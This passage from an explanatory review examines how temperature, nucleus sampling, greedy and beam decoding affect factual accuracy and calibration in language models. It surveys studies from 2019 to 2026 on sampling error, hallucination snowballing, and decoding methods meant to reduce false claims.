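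A user can also ask a model to state its confidence in a claim, but the stated number can differ from the share of sampled answers that make the claim. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly report that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, yet do not produce heads at that rate when they simulate the coin.

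The evidence on whether sampled or stated confidence is better calibrated has changed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared them using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's error was 0.14 when confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one, and 0.07 when the model stated a probability along with its answer. Stated confidence was also usually better calibrated for GPT-4 and two Claude models.

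Wang and colleagues found mostly the opposite when they tested five newer commercial models on three sets of questions. With 50 samples per question, the shares had lower error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.18 for shares and 0.52 for stated confidence. The shares were still far from calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer had an average share of 83.5% on SimpleQA but was right only 48.2% of the time.

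Developers can also include calibration in the reward. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sampled eight answers to each training question. A correct answer earned a reward for being correct, plus a further reward that increased with the share of the other seven answers that agreed with it. A wrong answer earned more when fewer of the others agreed with it. A reward for correctness alone is the same for eight identical wrong answers as for eight different wrong answers, so a model can learn to repeat one falsehood with apparent confidence.

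They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the Llama model's results on new questions from the same dataset.

| Training of the Llama model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-trained model | 18.8% | 0.295 |
| Reward for correctness only | 30.8% | 0.257 |
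| Reward for correctness and semantic calibration | 27.0% | 0.098 |

Calibration also improved on three sets of questions not used in training. The reward for correctness was essential, because accuracy fell to about 3% with the calibration reward alone. A model that is rarely correct can still earn the calibration reward by giving many different wrong answers.

Unlike Nakkiran and colleagues, Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-SE}$, which would be 0.22 for the painter's years, although the leading year has a probability of 0.40. A low error on their measure therefore does not mean that the leading claim's probability matches how often it is right. Their method also changes the distribution, while temperature scaling only changes how it is interpreted.

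### Dividing the error

If a model is fully calibrated, we can use its probabilities to calculate how much error comes from the distribution and how much sampling adds. Full calibration means that the probability of every claim, not just the leading one, matches how often it is true. Suppose such a model gives the probabilities from the painter example (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and five of 0.01) on a large number of questions. The first-ranked claim is then true on 40% of the questions, the second on 25%, and so on.

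Greedy decoding, which here always gives the leading claim, is right 40% of the time. A random draw is right when it happens to pick the true claim. It picks the first claim with probability 0.40, and that claim is true with probability 0.40, which contributes 0.16. Adding up the same product for all nine claims gives the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$0.40^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.10^2 + 5 \times 0.01^2 = 0.273$$

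A random draw is therefore right 27.3% of the time and wrong 72.7%. Always choosing the leading claim would still be wrong 60% of the time, and no other choice would do better, so 60 points of the error come from the distribution. Sampling adds the remaining 12.7.

The 12.7 points are the net increase in errors from drawing a claim at random instead of taking the leading one. In 24% of all cases the leading claim is true and a random draw misses it, but in another 11.3% the draw finds a true lower-ranked claim. The calculation splits the overall error rate across many questions, so it does not classify individual answers. About half of the individual wrong draws are decoding errors, because the true claim is about as likely to rank above the drawn claim as below it. Greedy decoding corrects only the decoding errors where the true claim ranks first.

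The sum of squares is also the probability that two independent draws agree. A tester could therefore estimate a fully calibrated model's error rate without knowing any correct answers, by counting how often two draws differ. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar result for classifiers trained several times with different random choices. If their combined predictions are calibrated across all classes, the classifiers' average error rate equals the rate at which two of them disagree. The two rates were close in tests on images.

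In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when the estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The experiments on base models do not fully establish the condition either. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration only for the leading claim, and they consider full calibration too strong to expect in general. Calibration of the leading claim is enough to support the 60-point figure but not the 12.7-point one. Suppose the leading year is right 40% of the time. If the model gives the true year no probability in the remaining cases, a random draw is right only 16% of the time. If the true year is always ranked second in those cases, a random draw is right 31% of the time.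 Sampling could therefore add between 9 and 24 points to the error rate.

For an uncalibrated model, even the first figure is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's average share of 83.5% on SimpleQA would imply 16.5 points of error in the distribution, but its leading answer was wrong on 51.8% of the questions. If a model repeats one false answer in every sample, its sum of squares is 1, so the calculation would give an error of zero.

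Underconfidence misleads in the other direction. Suppose that, after a chain of reasoning, a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is always right. The calculation would attribute 40 percentage points of error to the distribution, even though choosing the most common answer would remove all of it.

With such models, the tester needs a set of questions with known answers. The error rate of the most probable claims measures the error that comes from the model's distribution. Subtracting it from the error rate of single sampled answers to the same questions gives the error that sampling adds.

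## Testing how temperature and nucleus sampling affect factual accuracy

Researchers usually estimate how much sampling increases error by comparing one model's results under several decoding settings. In experiments from 2019 and 2022, greedy decoding produced clearly fewer false statements than nucleus sampling. In most experiments from 2026, newer models were about as accurate at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. At temperatures above 1, some models did much worse, often because they failed to finish an answer.

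### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison changes only the decoding setting. This has become harder with commercial models, whose developers now fix the temperature, ignore the user's setting or advise against changing it. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics test of Google's Gemini 3 models at temperature 0.7. Google then recommended 1.0, so the researchers repeated the test at that setting. For Gemini 3 Flash, only the temperature changed. But Google had since withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so the second test used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any change in Pro's score could therefore come from the new model or the new temperature.

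Each setting should also get the same questions, so that the tester can compare the answers one by one. Suppose that, of $n$ questions, a model gets $b$ right only at temperature 0 and $c$ right only at temperature 1. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and when $b$ and $c$ are similar, its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If the outcome changes on 10% of 1,094 questions, the 95% margin is about 1.9 percentage points. If each setting instead got its own set of 1,094 questions, with accuracy near 50%, the margin would be 4.2 points, too wide to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain.

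Settings that sample randomly need several draws per question, and temperature 0 also needs more than one run because servers do not always return the same text. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0 on two servers with the same hardware. When asked about things the documents did not contain, the model invented answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on the other. A gap of 2 percentage points between two temperatures can therefore be noise.

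The tester should count true claims, false claims, refusals and unfinished answers separately. A refusal lowers accuracy as much as a false claim does, so a setting that makes a model refuse more often can reduce both its accuracy and its number of false claims.

### Early experiments with base models

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, trained several base models and tested how often the models' statements agreed with Wikipedia. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on news articles. Each prompt contained the title and first sentence of one of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. An automatic fact checker labelled the first five sentences of each continuation as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or impossible to check.

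| Decoding method | Supported, of all sentences | Supported, of sentences that could be checked | Supported without repeats, of all sentences | Distinct four-word sequences per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 13.0% | 70.2% | 11.1% | 144 |
| Nucleus | 13.9% | 70.8% | 11.4% | 137 |
| Greedy | 19.6% | 78.7% | 12.1% | 67 |
| Beam search | 25.5% | 84.5% | 11.9% | 60 |
| Beam search that may not repeat phrases | 23.6% | 83.4% | 15.3% | 92 |
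| Wikipedia's own text | 36.6% | 93.0% | 36.6% | 222 |

Beam search seems to produce almost twice as many true statements as nucleus sampling, but most of the difference comes from repetition. When Massarelli and colleagues counted sentences supported by the same evidence as one, the two methods scored almost the same, at 11.9% and 11.4%.

Beam search still made fewer false statements. Excluding repeats, 81.6% of its checkable sentences were supported, compared with 68.9% for nucleus sampling. This implies about three different refuted statements per 100 sentences for beam search and five for nucleus sampling. A rule against repeating phrases barely lowered beam search's accuracy, so its advantage did not depend on repeating true statements. The result matters less in practice now because, according to Aboulalaâ, developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

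*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$ with greedy decoding on five base models, trained on the same text and ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The main measure was named-entity error, the share of names in the output that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For the largest model, switching from nucleus sampling to greedy decoding reduced this error from 33.3% to 20.9%, which left almost two thirds of it in place.

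Over the whole range, model size affected error more than the sampler did. Under nucleus sampling, error fell by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, while switching the largest model to greedy decoding removed 12 points. But the 30-point drop required a 4,200-fold increase in size. With greedy decoding, the 8.3-billion-parameter model had an error of 28.1%, lower than that of the 530-billion-parameter model under nucleus sampling.

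Greedy decoding again caused loops, which affected 15.9% of the largest model's texts, compared with 0.1% under nucleus sampling. After a correct prompt about the symptoms of lung cancer, the greedy text repeated one sentence about the number of diagnoses. Lee and colleagues also gave the model false prompts. After one that said drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, the greedy text added that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat can also prevent it. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so chance did not cause those claims.

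### Newer models at temperatures from 0 to 1

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on the same questions at temperatures 0 and 1, keeping all other settings the same. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer from memory. A response counts as complete if it gives every verified answer, partial if it gives only some of them, and failed if it gives none or adds a wrong one.

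The share of complete responses changed by at most 0.46 percentage points (five questions), and the change was not significant in any model under McNemar's test. At temperature 0, failed responses were 0.4 to 1.4 points less common in three models and 0.9 points more common in the fourth, Gemma-4-31B.

This is limited evidence about plain sampling because the standard settings that Pan and colleagues used for Gemma and the two Qwen models include nucleus and top-k cut-offs, which remove the tail of the distribution even at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, ran without a nucleus cut-off and had the largest rise in failures with sampling, but the increase was still small, from 23.0% to 24.4%.

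Temperature also made little difference to the accuracy of long answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The models were told to cite sources, and a judge with web search checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.

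| Subject | GLM-4.7, temperature 0 | GLM-4.7, temperature 0.6 | GLM-4.7, temperature 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, temperature 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Programming | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

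Each model's average hallucination rate differs by less than half a percentage point across temperatures. Rates on individual subjects vary more, but in no consistent direction. For GLM-4.7, the middle temperature was best on law and the highest was best on programming. Web search made far more difference than temperature, cutting the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%.

Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT models and left Gemini 3 at 1.0 on Google's advice, but they ran most other models in their ranking at 0. Such rankings therefore compare models at different temperatures. The small differences in the table suggest that temperature had little effect on the order, but outsiders can no longer test this on the newest models from these companies.

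Roig's study, the largest, used more than 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models on questions about documents in the prompt. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance, and some questions asked about people or details that did not exist. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), with documents of about 32,000 tokens and, for models that allowed it, 128,000 or 200,000.

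Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 (60%) combinations of model, document length and hardware. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points (97.4% versus 24.8% accuracy). A few models were more sensitive to temperature, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy varied by 7.9 points.

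Roig also reports that a temperature above 0 gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 53% of the combinations, and concludes that temperature 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The count does not support so strong a conclusion, because it compares three higher temperatures with only one setting at 0. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would give the lowest rate about 75% of the time. Temperature 0 also gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of combinations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. However, the 90 combinations are not independent, since the same models appear several times.

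In Roig's data, temperature had its clearest effect on loops. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on to the output limit in 14% of its responses at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1. With 200,000 tokens, the figures for GLM 4.7 were 2.6% and 0.05%. Unfinished responses are failures, but they differ from false claims, and users can usually see them.

Smaller tests also found little effect. In *MemoReason* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model answered 69.7% of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 0.5. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a system that answers from retrieved documents. Its factual score stayed between 0.972 and 0.985 across six temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with no trend.

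The choice of cut-off can matter more. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compared decoding methods on a small Qwen model that answers questions about images. The model hallucinated in 34% of answers under greedy decoding and beam search, 36% under nucleus sampling and 42% under top-k sampling.

The next table shows how much of the error under sampling disappeared when researchers switched to greedy decoding. The studies define error differently, so only the last column is roughly comparable across them.

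| Study and model | What counts as an error | Sampling | Greedy | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massarelli and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | Refuted, of sentences that could be checked | 29.2% | 21.3% | 27% |
| Lee and colleagues, 530 billion parameters | Names missing from the Wikipedia article | 33.3% | 20.9% | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | Failed responses | 24.4% | 23.0% | 6% |
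| Fan and colleagues, GLM-4.7 | Hallucinated claims or code | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hallucinated claims or code | 59.6% | 60.0% | None |

In every row, most of the error remains under greedy decoding. Random sampling did not cause this remaining error, but some of it may still come from decoding, because greedy decoding can miss the most probable claim.

### Contrary results and higher temperatures

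*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, for every model and question set. Asking each question ten times per setting strengthened the design, but the researchers used only questions that the model had already answered correctly. This left accuracy almost no room to rise, because it excluded every case in which random sampling would have replaced a false answer with a true one.

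In the example of the painter's year of birth, sampling at temperature 1 lowers a fully calibrated model's accuracy by 12.7 points. If the tester kept only the questions that greedy decoding got right, the drop would be 60 points, from 100% to 40%, because a random draw picks the leading year only 40% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that some correct answers are easier to lose than others, but it does not measure the net change in accuracy.

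Temperatures above 1 can substantially reduce accuracy. La Rosa (*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

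The lost accuracy came from responses that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer. These models had mostly stopped answering, but a tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that they had become much more likely to assert falsehoods. La Rosa also found that cut-offs such as nucleus sampling helped mainly where high temperature had seriously reduced accuracy. For models that stayed accurate as the temperature rose, no cut-off did better than plain temperature sampling.

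*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) examined much longer outputs. Eight models each wrote texts of about 8,000 tokens under 22 sampler settings, at seven temperatures from 0.7 to 3.0. Quality tended to be lower when the sampler could choose from more tokens at a typical step (rank correlation −0.77), and no setting remained usable above roughly 100 tokens. The judge scored quality rather than truth, so a well-written falsehood could still have scored highly.

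That result makes the order of operations important. Most software applies the temperature before the cut-off, so a high temperature lets more tokens pass the cut-off. In the painter example, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps four years at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the probabilities and expands the nucleus to seven years, including three that had a probability of only 0.01 at temperature 1. Applying the cut-off before raising the temperature would keep only the original four.

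Another method, min-p, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least $p$ times that of the most probable token. In the same experiments, text quality under min-p collapsed above temperature 1.3 with $p = 0.02$ and above 1.6 with $p = 0.1$, but not at 2.5 with $p = 0.3$. Setting $p = 0.3$ also leaves fewer tokens to choose from at ordinary temperatures.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern on a different kind of task. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects, at temperatures from 0 to 2. For Flash and Pro, results at 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were indistinguishable, while the smaller Flash Lite was best at 0.7 and got worse above 1. A temperature of 2 was worst in every case. At temperature 0, repeated runs gave nearly identical final outputs, but the models' reasoning differed from run to run.

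### Why the early and recent results differ

Post-training is probably a large part of the explanation. Massarelli, Lee and their colleagues tested base models, while Roig, Fan, Pan and their colleagues tested post-trained ones. Training on rewards and preferences tends to concentrate probability on the leading answer, so a random draw at temperature 1 usually picks the same claim as greedy decoding. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, for example, a single draw would differ from the most common answer about one time in six. Since that answer was wrong on more than half the questions, many of those draws would replace one wrong answer with another. Researchers could test this explanation directly by running a base model and its own post-trained version on the same prompts.

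Answer length seems to matter mainly when the sampler allows many improbable tokens, as it does with an unsharpened distribution or a temperature well above 1. A long text gives sampling more chances to pick a bad token, and both early experiments used open-ended continuations. But the answers in Fan and colleagues' test were also long and open-ended, and temperature made almost no difference to them.

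Differences in measurement account for part of the gap. Lee and colleagues' measure counts a name as an error if it is missing from one Wikipedia article. A true sentence about a related subject can therefore count against the model, and sampled text changes subject more often. To check the measure, one of the researchers judged 200 continuations by hand. These judgements correlated with the measure at −0.77, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when the researchers combined these labels with those of two paid annotators.

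However, a second measure showed a difference in the same direction. Wikipedia supported 31.9% of the largest model's greedy texts and 11.8% of its nucleus samples. Together with Massarelli and colleagues' figures excluding repeats, this result makes it unlikely that the early difference came only from how the researchers measured it.

Question difficulty also matters. Sampling adds errors by replacing true leading claims with false ones, so it can do less harm where few leading claims are true. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases in Fan and colleagues' test even at temperature 0, and in Pan and colleagues' comparison, no model gave a complete response to more than 23% of the questions. The lack of an effect on such hard questions doesn't prove that sampling is harmless on easier ones. Roig's results provide some evidence about easier questions, because the best models answered over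 90% of the document questions correctly and their accuracy still varied little. The accuracy of GLM 4.5, the most accurate of them, varied by 1.3 points across the four temperatures.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the prompt. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 invented résumés to match job advertisements likely to make it add skills the candidates lacked. Without safeguards, its average fell from 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. With instructions not to invent anything and a series of automatic checks, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

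Perhaps the most probable output contained false additions without the safeguard instructions and was an honest rewrite with them, and random sampling sometimes departed from it in both cases. But chance could also explain both trends, because errors with safeguards rose from three to six across all 25 résumés, and the counts without safeguards varied widely between résumés.

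## How one sampled word leads to further errors, and how to limit it

One wrong word can cause further errors, because every token the decoder picks becomes part of the context for all later predictions. Suppose a painter was born in 1961 and the model gives that year the highest probability, but the decoder samples 1959, which had a probability of only 10%. If the sentence continues "and turned 30 in", the most probable next token is 1989, which is consistent with the sampled year, rather than the correct 1991. The second error is now very likely, and switching to greedy decoding after the first would not prevent it.

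Models learn this behaviour from human writing, which is mostly consistent with itself. During training the context is always human text, but during generation it is the model's own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Such inherited errors complicate the test for telling decoding errors from distribution errors, because the result depends on which context the tester fixes at the start. The model ranks the true year first when the context is only the original question, but it ranks 1989 first when the context includes "1959", which makes the error a distribution error. To find out whether a text inherited an error, a tester has to ask about the claim separately, in a new conversation.

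### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran this test on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (the correct answer was always yes)
- whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college (always no)
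- whether a traveller could get from one city to another using 12 listed flights (always no)

Under greedy decoding, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No" and then gave an explanation. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and listed the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

The researchers then extracted the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these claims snowballed hallucinations. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors.

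The figures may overstate what the models could recognise. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the correct answer to the question that exposes the false claim is always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" to short factual questions would also score well.

These errors occurred under greedy decoding, so random sampling did not start them. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the model having to answer immediately. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and under standard conjectures in complexity theory that is not enough to decide whether a large number is prime or whether a route exists through a large network. The first word is therefore often a guess, and the explanation has to fit it. Raising the temperature to 0.9 barely changed GPT-4's error rate (82% instead of 83%). In a later version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern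 in Llama 2, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. Beam search did not remove the problem either.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped much more, reducing ChatGPT's error rate to 9% and GPT-4's to 4%. Models that reason before they answer, as GPT-6 Astra always does, no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word, so the original error rates are mainly of historical interest. But an error in the reasoning can also lead to further errors. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its route. When the 2024 version combined three problems in each question, both OpenAI models were wrong more than half the time even with step-by-step reasoning.

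A more direct test of the mechanism is to put a false statement into the context and measure the effect. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this with models that answer questions about images. When the conversation contained a model's earlier false description, the performance of open models fell by at least 31%, even though they still had the image.

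### Do errors spread faster in larger models?

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that snowballing gets worse as models grow, and opens by stating that bigger language models are less reliable. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with reasoning switched off. The models wrote biographies, long answers to open-ended questions, and descriptions of subjects that people had raised with chatbots. A Claude model then checked each factual claim, using web search for the first two tasks and a fixed set of web pages for the third.

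In nearly every case, claims were unsupported more often towards the end of a response than at the start. On biographies, Chakrabarti measured a relative rise of 1.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 230% for the largest. The table expresses these figures as the share of claims that were unsupported at the start and end of a response.

| Qwen3 model | Biographies, start | Biographies, end | Open-ended questions, start | Open-ended questions, end | Chatbot subjects, start | Chatbot subjects, end |
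|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 97% | 99% | 63% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 95% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 88% |
| 4 billion | 67% | 92% | 27% | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| 8 billion | 42% | 69% | 21% | 42% | 50% | 87% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 36% | 19% | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 14% | 45% | 11% | 28% | 45% | 85% |

Over a biography, the largest model's error rate more than triples, from 14% to 45%, while the smallest model's stays near 97%. Because the smallest model starts at 97%, its error rate could not rise by more than 3% in relative terms. On all three tasks, the largest model is more accurate than the smallest at the end of a response. On biographies and open-ended questions, it is also more accurate at the end than the smallest is at the start. Bigger models are less reliable only when reliability is measured by the relative decline over a response.

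In percentage points, the decline does not consistently grow or shrink with model size. On open-ended questions it is steepest for the 4-billion-parameter model (23 points, against 17 for the largest), while on chatbot subjects it is steepest for the largest (40 points). Odds are a fairer scale because they have no ceiling at 100%. On open-ended questions, the odds that a claim was unsupported grew over the course of a response by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the largest. On this scale, larger models seem to decline somewhat faster, but most of the difference appears by 4 billion parameters.

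Unsupported claims could become more common later in a response because a biography usually starts with well-known facts, such as nationality and profession, and moves on to obscure ones, so the rise does not show that earlier errors caused later ones. Chakrabarti therefore also compared neighbouring claims, using only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. The ratio between the two figures rises with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71, but the difference is 20 or 21 percentage points for every model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of this difference may still come from the subject matter, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure episode.

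The pattern does not depend on random sampling. On a smaller set of 32 prompts, an unsupported claim was 1.4 to 2.1 times as likely after another unsupported claim under greedy decoding, and 1.1 to 1.8 times as likely at temperature 1. Chakrabarti treats snowballing as a property of decoding, which is true in the sense that every decoder puts its own output back into the context.

### Average disagreement and its spread

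To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, called the oracle, and measures how much they disagree about each possible next token $x$:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

Here $p_M$ is the model's probability and $p_O$ is the oracle's. A positive value means that the model rates the token higher than the oracle does. Averaged over the model's own distribution, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

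$$E[\delta^2] = (E[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The average gap $E[\delta]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread across the candidates. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens 0.5 each and the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The values of $\delta$ are −0.59 and 1.61, so the average gap is 0.51 and the variance is 1.21, which is 82% of the total squared disagreement.

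Chakrabarti found that this share rises with size, from 31% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 49% for the 14-billion one, and concluded that errors in larger models increasingly come from risk. That conclusion should be treated with caution, because the share eventually rises for any model that approaches the oracle, even while both parts of the disagreement shrink, as they did in Chakrabarti's data. If the model in the example improves to 0.8 and 0.2, the average gap falls to 0.04 and the variance to 0.11, but the variance's share rises to 98%. When two distributions are close, the average gap is about half the variance, so the squared gap shrinks much faster than the variance as the model improves.

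The model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the oracle, a stronger model, both jump at the first unsupported claim in a response. The rise in uncertainty halves within one token, while the rise in the spread of the disagreement takes three to five tokens to halve. The model can therefore continue confidently after a mistake while the oracle still rates the candidate tokens very differently. But a few tokens cover only part of a sentence, and the spread then settles close to its earlier level. If the mistake affects claims several sentences later, it must be because the mistake remains in the text.

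Chakrabarti adds that semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for later claims in a run of unsupported ones than for the first. This would make the later claims harder to detect. The comparison scored each claim by whether 25 other responses to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. A weakness of this method is that if none of those responses mentions an obscure detail, they all fall into the last group and the entropy is zero, even if the model would be uncertain when asked about that detail.

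### An intervention that consults a stronger model

Chakrabarti also tested whether reducing the spread would prevent later errors. The oracle ran alongside the model and compared probabilities at every token. Where the model gave unusually little probability to the oracle's preferred token, the procedure replaced the model's distribution for two tokens with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

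In this formula, $\mu$ is the average gap before the change. The term with $\lambda$ penalises tokens whose gap is far from that average, and $\nu$ keeps the average of $\delta$ at $\mu$.

The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% in all six models tested. It fell from 61% to 39% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and from 46% to 12% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The responses stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models did not improve by writing less.

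The interpretation depends on whether the procedure only made sampling less random or also brought in the oracle's knowledge. To support the first reading, Chakrabarti points out that the average gap did not change, and that the formula penalises tokens the oracle rates either unusually high or unusually low. The formula therefore does not simply copy the oracle's answer. Increasing the spread instead of reducing it gave no improvement in four of the six models.

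But when the model gives two tokens exactly the same probability, temperature and the usual cut-offs have no basis for favouring one over the other. The intervention can strongly favour one, based only on the oracle's rating. The oracle also determines where the intervention happens, which is at points where it rates a token higher than the model does. Fixing the average gap limits the oracle's contribution but does not eliminate it. An experiment with a comparison model no more accurate than the one under test would help to separate the two explanations.

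The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 experiments used only about 20 texts per model. Chakrabarti describes the reductions as an upper limit, because anyone who can run the stronger model at every token could also let it write the answer.

In a second experiment, the procedure acted only on the words between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Selection could explain some of this effect. Every second claim was unsupported to begin with, so any change that led the model to write a different sentence would sometimes have produced a true one. In the earlier counts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time, yet the procedure prevented only 33% to 39% of its second errors.

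### Sampling the opening and searching for the rest

A more practical approach, which needs no oracle, allows randomness where a sentence could go in many directions and removes it where the sentence states a fact. Massarelli and colleagues proposed delayed beam search, which samples the beginning of each sentence and completes it with beam search. In their best version, the decoder drew only the first token at random, from the 100 most probable, and then tracked six partial texts. The random token varies the text, which prevents many repetitions, and the search picks a probable way to finish the sentence.

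Human annotators checked the output for 200 prompts against Wikipedia:

| Decoding method | Repeated sentences | Supported, of sentences that could be checked | Supported without repeats, of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 16.0% | 41.4% | 20.1% |
| Greedy | 35.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0% | 50.2% | 23.3% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 64.6% | 20.1% |

Delayed beam search produced the largest number of distinct supported statements, but plain beam search was more accurate. The annotators also found greedy decoding hardly more accurate than top-k sampling, whereas by the automatic checker's scores, it was 8.5 points ahead. The two may be so close partly because this version of top-k sampled from only the two most probable tokens.

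The benefit depends on keeping the random opening short. As the sampled part got longer, the number of supported sentences fell towards the level of top-k sampling, presumably because the model began to sample names and dates too.

### Narrowing the nucleus within a sentence

Lee and colleagues applied the same idea gradually. They reasoned that almost any grammatical opening can lead to a true sentence, but that few words can complete it truthfully once the subject is fixed. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the nucleus threshold as the sentence goes on. At token $t$ of a sentence, the threshold is

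$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

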